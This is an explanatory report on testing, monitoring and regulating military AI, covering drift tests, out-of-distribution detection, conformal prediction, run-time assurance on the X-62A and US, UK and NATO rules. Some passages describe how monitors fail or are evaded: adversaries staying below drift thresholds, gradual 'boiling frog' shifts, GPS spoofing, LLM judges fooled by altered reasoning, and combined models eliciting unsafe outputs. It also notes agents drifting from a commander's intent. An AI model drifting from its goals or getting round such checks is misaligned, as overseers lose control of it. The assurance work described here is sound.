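The third stability assumption is that the agent's goal stays the same. An agent may move a unit to a lower priority because new intelligence justifies the change, or because the agent has misunderstood the commander's intent. The order can be the same in both cases, so a tester who looks only at the order cannot tell useful adaptation from drift.

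To restore some confidence, Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims, three of which concern stability. Testers should be able to tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation, trace it to its cause, and correct it throughout the system in time for the mission. To tell a real change from normal variation, they can repeat the same task with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed. To trace its cause, they can vary only the memory, or replay a recorded run with the tools' original responses. Replay reproduces only the recorded interactions, so it cannot show how the whole deployed system would behave.

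Correction is harder because an agent may have copied a false belief into summaries, passed it to other agents and acted on it before anyone noticed. Deleting the original entry leaves the copies in place. Restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory removes them, but also discards valid information gathered since. To check how far an agent has moved from its tested state, a force could keep a frozen copy with the original model, settings and memory, and periodically give both the same sample of live inputs. Differences between their outputs would show the effect of accumulated memory, but not which version was right.

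Richard and colleagues think the public evidence does not support a broad claim that such a system will behave well. They think testers may be able to support claims about a specific role in stated conditions, the correctness of an agent's steps as well as its final answer, enforceable limits on its most serious actions, and the measured variation between runs. For example, a force could claim that a planning agent proposes supply routes within one region and cannot issue orders without approval. This would be less useful than a claim about planning in general, but testers could say what evidence would count against it.

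Even these claims depend on methods that need more work. Testers often use another language model to judge an agent's steps. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Good results for separate agents are also limited evidence of how they will behave as a team. In another experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure does not predict how often a military team of agents would fail.

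Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. They ran no tests of military agents and chose their interviewees through personal relationships. Classified programs may already have better methods. The researchers also left human supervision out of their assessment of remedies, although commanders may rely on it most when other evidence is weak. Their conclusions apply least to a frozen image classifier, which has no memory of past missions and cannot change its goal.

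They do not specify how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a new test. A low threshold would take systems out of service because of normal variation, while a high one could let the naval agent's mistaken inferences build up for weeks.

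## Monitoring and run-time limits after fielding

A force that operates a learning system has to decide how much change should trigger a new test. It can estimate before fielding how quickly the system's performance will decay, but it can check that estimate only by watching the system in service. A monitor is a program that runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when a measured quantity changes too much. Run-time assurance lets such a program take control from the learned software when a vehicle is about to cross a stated limit.

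### What a monitor can measure

A monitor for the hypothetical vehicle classifier could start by comparing the brightness or background colour of today's images with that of the test images. It can do this immediately because nobody has to label the images first.

A monitor could also track the classifier's confidence, which often falls when accuracy does. But confidence can stay high even when accuracy falls sharply, as happened in the Air Force's target recognition test.

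If developers train several classifiers separately, the monitor can count how often they disagree. Whenever they do, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because models trained on the same 50 flights tend to make the same mistakes in conditions those flights didn't cover.

The commander most wants to know whether the labels were right, but in war he or she finds out late or never. After a strike, a drone may photograph a burnt-out truck that nobody can identify. The reports that do arrive are a biased sample, because crews look closely at vehicles labelled military, which they may attack, and fly past those labelled civilian, so they rarely discover wrong civilian labels. There are also few reports. If analysts can confirm five vehicles a week and the error rate doubles from 7 to 14 per cent, they will see about one extra error every three weeks.

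### A drift test with numbers

Suppose the monitor keeps 400 independent test images as a reference and compares them every evening with 100 images from that day. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. One evening the results for brightness, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, are:

| Brightness at most | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
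|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images (%) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 85 | 100 |
| Today's images (%) | 6 | 18 | 41 | 74 | 100 |
| Gap (points) | 4 | 12 | 19 | 11 | 0 |

The images have become brighter. If no larger gap lies between these points, D is 0.19. With *n* reference images and *m* new ones, the monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds roughly:

*c* × √[(*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)]

The constant *c* is 1.36 for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1.63 for 1 per cent and 1.95 for 0.1 per cent. Here the square root is 0.112, which gives thresholds of 0.152, 0.182 and 0.218. A gap of 0.19 therefore raises the alarm at the 5 and 1 per cent levels but not at 0.1 per cent.

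A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. For example, a lasting change might lower the true share of images with brightness of at most 0.6 from 60 to 45 per cent. The following figures for this case are approximate, based only on that point on the brightness scale, and calculated as if each evening's test were independent.

| False-alarm level | Threshold for D | Average time between false alarms | Chance of detecting the change each day | Average delay |
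|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.152 | 20 days | 49% | 2 days |
| 1% | 0.182 | 100 days | 28% | 3.5 days |
| 0.1% | 0.218 | 1,000 days | 11% | 9 days |

Pooling four days of images before each test helps detect a small change. At the 0.1 per cent level, the threshold falls to 0.138, each test has a 64 per cent chance of detecting the change, and the average delay drops from nine days to about six. But the monitor might then take four days to detect even a large change, such as the air force's move to a snowfield.

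Real monitors are likely to give more false alarms than this. If all 100 images come from one flight, the alarm may go off on most days because the images share the same weather and time of day. A monitor that tests 20 independent features at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance each evening of giving at least one false alarm.

*On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning* (Cody, Li and Beling, 2024) shows how engineers could write a drift test in an existing format for testing electronics. The test compares current inputs with a reference distribution and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold. Software can distribute such a test, but whoever sets it up still has to choose the comparison method and the threshold.

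### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A drift test compares batches of images, so it can miss a single unfamiliar vehicle. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each image differs from the training data and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's lack of confidence. Other methods measure how far the classifier's internal features for the image lie from those for the training images, or use a separate model to estimate how probable the image is.

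All of these methods have failed on simple examples. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the confidence score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The score did better than chance, but they also reported that a classifier of handwritten digits was 91 per cent confident about random noise. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues used photographs of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks to train models to estimate the probability of images. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photograph they had trained on.

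Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that detectors built on an ordinary classifier make some errors that no tuning can remove. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate the two, so it can confidently label an aeroplane that has some of those features as a cat or a dog. These detectors also treat uncertainty as unfamiliarity, so they may flag a blurred picture of a common truck.

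Even a fairly good detector gives mostly false flags when unfamiliar vehicles are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are of new kinds, and the detector flags 60 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. Crews get 60 correct flags and 495 false ones, and the detector misses 40 unfamiliar vehicles.

### Prediction sets that adjust to errors

Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single label with a set of possible labels, called a prediction set. Developers take images with known answers that the model did not train on, and record the probability the classifier gave each right answer. For a target error rate of 10 per cent, they choose a cut-off that nine in ten of these probabilities reach. In service, the prediction set contains every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. It will include the right label about 90 per cent of the time if the new images come from the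 same population as those used to set the cut-off.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès dropped that condition by correcting the cut-off after every answer. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the rate used to build the set for image *t*. Let *e*ₜ be 1 if the set misses the right label and 0 if it includes it. Then:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − *e*ₜ)

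The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, so the following sets become larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.005, so the sets slowly shrink again.

The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. Once αₜ falls below zero, the sets contain every label and cannot miss, and once it rises above one, they are empty and always miss. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After *T* images, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

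[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γ*T*)

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the share of misses in any sequence of 1,000 images will be within 1.9 percentage points of 10 per cent, even if an opponent has chosen the sequence.

For the vehicle classifier, the guarantee is much less useful than it sounds. Each correction requires the true label, so if labels arrive a month late, the corrections do too. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so the hundred or so misses could include every ambulance. With only two labels, a set that contains both is always correct but gives the crew no information. After a severe shift, the method may have to output both labels most of the time to meet the guarantee.

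The method is much better suited to tasks where the correct answer soon becomes known. For example, a program might predict the area where a vehicle it is tracking will be in ten seconds, and the sensor then shows whether the vehicle was there.

### How run-time assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce the method. The system would have worked in the same way with a neural network in the pilot's place:

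1. The learned controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and checks whether the fallback could still keep it within the limits.
3. If so, the switch lets the command through unchanged.
4. If not, the switch hands control to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have verified.
5. The learned controller regains control once the aircraft is safe again or, in some designs, only after meeting a stated release condition.

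The limits have to be mathematical. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman at (*x*, *y*) that must stay at least 30 metres from a lead aircraft at the same height, at (*a*, *b*):

√[(*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)²] − 30 ≥ 0

The monitor has to allow for how the aircraft can move. If it checked only this inequality, it would act too late, since two aircraft 31 metres apart and closing fast still satisfy it. Suppose a drone approaches a boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, and a half-second delay adds 10 metres, so the fallback must take over 50 metres from the boundary.

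The guarantee depends on these numbers being right. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 metres to stop and ends up 10 metres past the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it.

The main advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers can verify the monitor, switch and fallback without relying on the learned controller, so they don't have to repeat that work when developers retrain it. This avoids much of the retesting, but only for the limits that the monitor enforces. A bad controller might trigger the fallback every few seconds and never complete a mission, and Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

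### The ASTM practice

The standards organisation ASTM has published a practice for building such systems, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It is mainly for uncrewed aircraft with functions that engineers cannot certify by traditional methods. One of its aims is to let developers upgrade those functions after certification with little change to the approval.

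The practice adds an input manager, which checks data for consistency before the monitor uses them. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the current version in *ASTM F3269*, written while that version was still a draft. The protective parts must meet the same assurance level that the function they protect would need. If a learned autopilot does a job that calls for the highest level, the monitor, switch and fallback all need that level.

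The designers must also list the conditions in which the learned function is supposed to work. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

### Limits that nobody can write down

Altitude suits this scheme well because an instrument can measure it independently of the learned software, and engineers can write the limit as an inequality and use physics to predict what the fallback will do.

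A label such as "this is a civilian truck" has none of these advantages. To check it, the monitor would have to tell civilian trucks from military ones, which would make it another vehicle classifier. If engineers had one they could verify, they would use it instead of the original. Under the ASTM rule, designers should not let the classifier make the decision alone if they have no monitor that can detect wrong labels.

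Engineers can still put limits around the classifier. Software could block the weapon from firing within 500 metres of a listed hospital, outside an assigned area, or without an operator's approval. These limits would reduce the harm from wrong labels, but the weapon could stay within all of them and still hit an ambulance on an open road.

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. It lists ethics among the problems the method helps with, because the wrapper enforces predefined constraints. But the wrapper can enforce only constraints that someone can define in measurable terms, and the department says that determining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

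### Learned software on the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme shows that developers can change learned software quickly when fixed limits protect the aircraft. The programme's AI agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. According to The Air Current, the jet's "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged for the AI flights. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said every flight test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

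Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flight tests in December 2022 for ACE and Autonomous Air Combat Operations. Engineers switched between the two programmes' algorithms in minutes. An official from the latter said that, thanks to the safety trips, its team could update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the ACE team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, and that in dogfights against crewed F-16s, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart.

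The 21 flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024), and DARPA's *ACE* mentions further demonstrations in 2024. The code changes average about 4,800 lines per flight, but the line count is a poor measure of how much the learned part changed, because retraining can alter every parameter of a model without changing a line of code.

Kohler also reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but does not cover the other flights or give a count of automatic trips. Even 21 flights without any intervention would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that interventions are needed on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights, assuming the software did not change.

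Later flights on the same aircraft tested what happens when a pilot tries to break the limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, their program blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = exp(−β × max(0, *h*))

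Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the fallback took over now, and β sets how sharply the program intervenes. Suppose *h* is in feet and β is 0.01. At a margin of 500 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the pilot has almost full control. At 70 feet, λ is about 0.5, and at zero the fallback has complete control.

The pilot flew toward an altitude floor, a ceiling and a boundary on the map, and the aircraft crossed none of them. When the pilot pulled hard against a 4 g limit, the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. The model also represented the aircraft as a point and left out wind. Singletary and colleagues nonetheless count all 14 test points as successes.

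This is good evidence that the method can hold a fighter within simple limits, although Singletary heads a company that develops such software. The method was supervising a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper, tested a similar method in simulation with a neural network as the controller. The simulated X-62A flew towards another aircraft, and the run-time layer made the evasive manoeuvre.

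Testing on the X-62A does not come close to combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, it still flew with test pilots who could disengage the AI.

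### Monitors and fallbacks in war

A force can detect some changes, such as a militia's switch to the same white pickup trucks that farmers drive, only by checking the classifier's labels against what the vehicles turn out to be. In this case, the drift test finds no gap, the out-of-distribution detector flags nothing, the classifier's confidence scores stay high, and other models give the same labels. If pickups make up four in ten vehicles and half of them are now military, analysts who identify 30 randomly chosen vehicles should find about seven errors instead of two. This check requires the force to investigate some vehicles labelled civilian, which takes extra flights and may put people at risk.

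An opponent who knows about the drift test can stay below its threshold. Disguising one vehicle in ten cannot move any feature's cumulative distribution by more than 0.10. At the 0.1 per cent significance level, a shift of that size in brightness would raise the alarm on about one day in 60, even if the classifier mislabelled every disguised vehicle. The opponent can also introduce the change gradually, in a "boiling frog" attack. If the monitor's reference images are replaced every week, each small step will pass the test. A monitor that keeps the original images should eventually detect the total change, but it will also raise an alarm every autumn.

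Jamming can remove several protections at once. A monitor at headquarters stops receiving images, adaptive conformal prediction stops receiving outcomes, and a remote operator can no longer act as the fallback. The aircraft then depends on the monitors it carries, and an opponent may attack their data too. If a false satellite signal shifts the aircraft's apparent position by a kilometre, the onboard monitor will enforce a boundary in the wrong place. An input manager might flag a sudden jump by comparing the signal with the aircraft's speed and heading, but a slowly growing error is harder to detect.

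The fallback can be dangerous too. Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as theirs, which is sensible over a test range but could be fatal with a missile approaching. Suppose a low evasive manoeuvre carries a 5 per cent risk of hitting the ground and a 10 per cent risk from the missile, while pulling up removes the ground risk but raises the missile risk to 40 per cent. A monitor that checks only altitude would trigger the pull-up, raising the chance of losing the aircraft from about 15 to 40 per cent. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose fallback ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. This is meant to keep the drone away from populated places, but ending a flight over a town could kill people.

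Published safety work has mostly avoided this problem. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned formation flight and assumes daylight, preplanned scenarios, no adversary, and a safety pilot ready to take over. The ASTM rule would require designers to forbid operation wherever no safe fallback exists, which might rule out much of a combat mission.

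Hobbs and colleagues say designers should consider, among other things, varying tolerance for risk and the ability to turn the system off. Nobody can turn the system off on an uncrewed aircraft that has lost contact, so commanders would have to decide before take-off which limits still apply under attack. An opponent who works out those limits could exploit them, for instance by flying close enough to trigger the separation rule and make the aircraft break off its attack.

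## What military rules now require

Defence ministries have written rules on how much evidence a force needs before fielding a learning system and while using it. The American rules for autonomous weapons require much more than a good average score, but they contain almost no numbers and do not cover many systems that help people choose targets.

### Binding rules and guidance

US Department of Defense directives set policy and assign responsibilities, while instructions and manuals contain the procedures. Staff must follow all three. Guidebooks offer advice, and the department notes in its autonomy guidebook that the document "is not a directive".

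The department can amend or waive any of these documents itself, because none is an act of Congress. It cannot waive testing duties set by statute, such as the federal law that bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists the documents that a software programme had to consult as of November 2025. The table below combines entries from that list with three documents on AI and autonomy.

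| Document | Date | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Binding | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Instruction 5000.89 | November 2020 | Binding | Test and evaluation in general |
| Instruction 5000.87 | October 2020 | Binding | Buying software |
| Manual 5000.101 | 2024 | Binding | Operational tests of AI-enabled systems |
| Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway | 2022 | Supplementary | 64 tasks for putting the department's AI principles into practice |
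| Test framework and guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | 2024 | Supplementary | How to test AI |
| Autonomy guidebook | September 2025 | Advisory | Developmental tests of autonomous systems |

It is less clear how binding the department's memoranda are. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who reviewed their use for Congress's audit office, as saying that the memo is "not a department instruction". Directive 3000.09 gives the department's AI principles and the 2022 pathway more force for weapons, because it requires any use of AI in weapons to be consistent with both.

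### Which systems Directive 3000.09 covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank the candidates.

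What the directive requires for the hypothetical vehicle classifier depends on what the air force connects it to, even if the model and its errors over snow stay the same. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply if the classifier flies on an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. If the classifier is part of an armed drone and points out vehicles to an operator who chooses the targets, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and must meet the directive's testing rules. If the drone attacks whatever the classifier labels military, without waiting for an operator, it normally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

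The directive excludes unarmed systems, which leaves a large gap because labels from a reconnaissance aircraft may lead to an air strike an hour later. Analysis tools separate from any weapon also appear to fall outside the directive. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, US Central Command used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Other rules still apply to these tools, but the directive's specific requirements for retesting and monitoring do not.

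Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles. These weapons must still meet the testing rules.

### What the directive requires of tests

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational tests, however the department buys it. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An error rate measured on images that no opponent has tried to influence could not meet this standard on its own. The directive also counts errors caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys as failures, so a contractor couldn't excuse a wrong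 label on the grounds that the enemy had painted the truck.

The rule on AI robustness is weaker. Testers must verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the result depends on what those requirements cover. A classifier whose requirements cover only desert and snow could pass without being tested over forest. The general demand for realistic conditions should prevent this, but only if the testers know that the next campaign may be in forest.

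After initial operational testing, any change to a weapon must go through "appropriate" tests to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must use automated tools where feasible and identify any new operating states. An operating state is what the system is doing, such as searching, tracking or attacking. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and changes in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, directs this work.

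These provisions suit software whose states engineers can list. Retraining the classifier might leave every state and transition unchanged but make the model worse at recognising ambulances. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but it concerns critical safety features. It might not cover a fall in ordinary accuracy, and whether it covers ambulance recognition depends on whether someone has listed that as a critical safety feature.

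The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Rapid reprogramming would help a force respond to new enemy equipment, and Maven's developers had to do the same in Ukraine. But each update produces another version that needs testing, and the directive does not specify how much testing an urgent update needs.

Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, the three officials must also verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, its data inputs and how it is used. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval.

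| Concern | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Additional rules for weapons that need senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Tests in realistic conditions | New approval if missions, environments or targets differ substantially |
| Attack | Tests against adaptive adversaries, and repeated cyber tests under Instruction 5000.89 | New approval if expected countermeasures differ substantially |
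| Change after testing | Tests that critical safety features have not degraded | New approval if algorithms differ substantially |
| Monitoring | The owner must watch for changes in design or environment that call for more tests | Monitoring of environment, inputs and use in place before fielding |
| Urgent need | No waiver in the directive | The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the approval |

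The list of changes that require new approval matches the main ways test evidence goes out of date. Its weakness is the word "substantially". If monthly retraining counted as a substantial change to the algorithms, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to approve the classifier every month. The department would more likely define the original approval broadly enough to include retraining, and nobody outside would then know how much the current model differed from the approved version.

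The directive gives no error rate, number of trials or retest interval. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI parts of a weapon. The directive requires the CDAO to issue policy and guidance on how to define requirements for AI and make them testable.

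Leaving numbers out of the directive is defensible because it covers everything from missile defences to armed drones, and a failure rate that is acceptable for a decoy could be intolerable for a weapon used near a city. The directive sensibly ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But it leaves each programme to set its own figure, and a programme under pressure to field a weapon has an incentive to choose one that is easy to meet.

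### More detail in the guidance

Manual 5000.101 is more specific about test data and requires a hidden test set. But it does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, which many of the newest systems depend on.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends a wider range of techniques: assurance cases, adversarial tests, run-time assurance, continuous testing and tests after acceptance. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Programme managers are not required to follow any of this advice. The guidebook also excludes human decision aids that do not act physically, so it offers little direct help with a tool like Maven.

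Lugo and Davis examined whether a programme office could use these documents to write a plan. They invented two programmes, one buying an AI-enabled system and the other conventional software, and followed both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. In this phase an office must write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. At each step they recorded whether the documents gave explicit, partial or no support for the needs of AI.

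The pathway handled frequent releases and general cybersecurity well, and it was judged a viable basis for testing AI. Its core documents gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. The supplementary guidance filled only some of these gaps. An office that follows only the core documents could therefore write a complete test strategy for the classifier without saying when the test results stop being valid.

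Lugo and Davis conclude that programme offices have to interpret the rules themselves, and do so inconsistently. They propose a special track for AI within the pathway. Their evidence comes from reading documents and considering how they would apply to a hypothetical programme. This shows what the rules fail to specify, but not what programme offices do in practice, since a capable office may do much better than the rules require and a poor one may ignore even the clear parts.

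MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction governs programmers' tools, but a similar record for learned models in the field would address the weakness in tracing that Lugo and Davis found.

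### Britain, NATO and other states

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Part 1 of a Joint Service Publication is binding direction and part 2 is guidance. The ministry published the JSP 936 directive in November 2024. It builds on the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The policy also requires the ministry to regularly review and test the limits of acceptable performance, particularly as systems learn or move to new contexts. This covers both distribution shift and change after testing, but the policy sets no interval or threshold. The Military Aviation Authority gives more specific advice for British military aviation and recommends frozen models for early uses.

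NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy. The reliability principle calls for systems to have well-defined uses, and for their safety, security and robustness to be tested and assured within those uses throughout their life. It closely follows a principle that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. The shared wording helps allies agree on what to ask of each other, but it doesn't specify a test method, so two allies could claim to follow it after running very different tests.

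The United States also promoted the legally non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states undertake to test military AI rigorously throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded.

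Binding international law is less specific about testing. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A lawyer can hardly determine this for a learning system without evidence of how it behaves, but the article does not specify any tests. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

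### Speed as policy

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which prioritizes speed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that the strategy set new development timelines and called for an "AI first" force. The strategy also directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions.

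According to War on the Rocks, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. Read literally, this power extends to every document in the first table. The board could waive a test requirement without a declaration of urgent military need, which Directive 3000.09 requires for waiving senior approval. The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release.

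Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay is dangerous. The essay in War on the Rocks agrees that many barriers should have been removed long ago. It reports that a single security authorisation for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while models may change every few weeks. If a tenth of the vehicles in the area change each month, as assumed earlier for the hypothetical classifier, all of them would be unfamiliar after ten months and its accuracy would be down to 55 per cent. Its test results would be out of date well before a year-long approval was complete.

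This is a stronger argument against slow paperwork than against testing. The air force in the example could make five flights in 30 days, and five flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 45 per cent. That may be enough for a tool that drafts routine reports. For one that ranks targets, the force needs either to run more trials in the same time, which takes more testers and ranges, or to use the tool more narrowly until it has more evidence.

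Critics say the department has cut the capacity it would need for this. War on the Rocks reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced DOT&E's staff by roughly half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Directive 3000.09 makes DOT&E responsible for directing data collection and tests of later changes. The directive's testing duties apply whether or not a weapon is on the list, but once a programme leaves the list, DOT&E no longer approves its test plan or independently evaluates it.

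The essay also says the department relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors. The department's most recent public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. On 1 May 2026 the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation staff to match. In a memorandum signed on 5 June, the president called for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts, but directed no funding to the work and did not say which office was responsible for assurance. War on the Rocks is arguing for more investment, so it has reason to stress the shortages. Its central claim does not depend on every detail, because waiving a required test still leaves the department without the evidence that test would have produced.

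The department has tried to buy some of the missing capacity. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for an evaluation "harness", a common system for testing AI models from any supplier. Peck, writing in Military Times, reports that the harness should:

- test new models against mission-specific benchmarks as developers release them
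- compare people alone, AI alone and the two together
- simulate degraded networks and other operational stress in a repeatable way
- attack models automatically with adversarial prompts and known patterns
- favour no supplier or type of model

Companies had until 24 March to respond. The specification is broad and sensible, and the comparison with people alone would supply the human baseline that the Maven team lacked. Automated attacks would make results comparable between models, but they resemble the fixed attacks that many published defences withstood until researchers tailored new attacks to them. The call invited bids but did not require programmes to use the harness. Months later, the department had missed a July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, and War on the Rocks still described it as having no independent infrastructure for checking whether Maven had caught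 up with human analysts.

### The GAO's ten cases

On 14 October 2026, the GAO published its review of how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI policy. The department had reported 378 AI use cases by February. The GAO surveyed the five armed services, three defence agencies and two commands about one case each. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

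| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements for the system align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |

The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to whether test evidence stays valid. A programme that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system cannot reliably tell when its test results no longer apply. Seven programmes said they planned to monitor their systems, but their answers do not show what they would measure or what would trigger a retest. On risks, the four negative answers are more worrying than the six positive ones, since any system used in war carries operational risks and a competent review should find some. However, Czyz told KJZZ that some projects were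 at an early stage.

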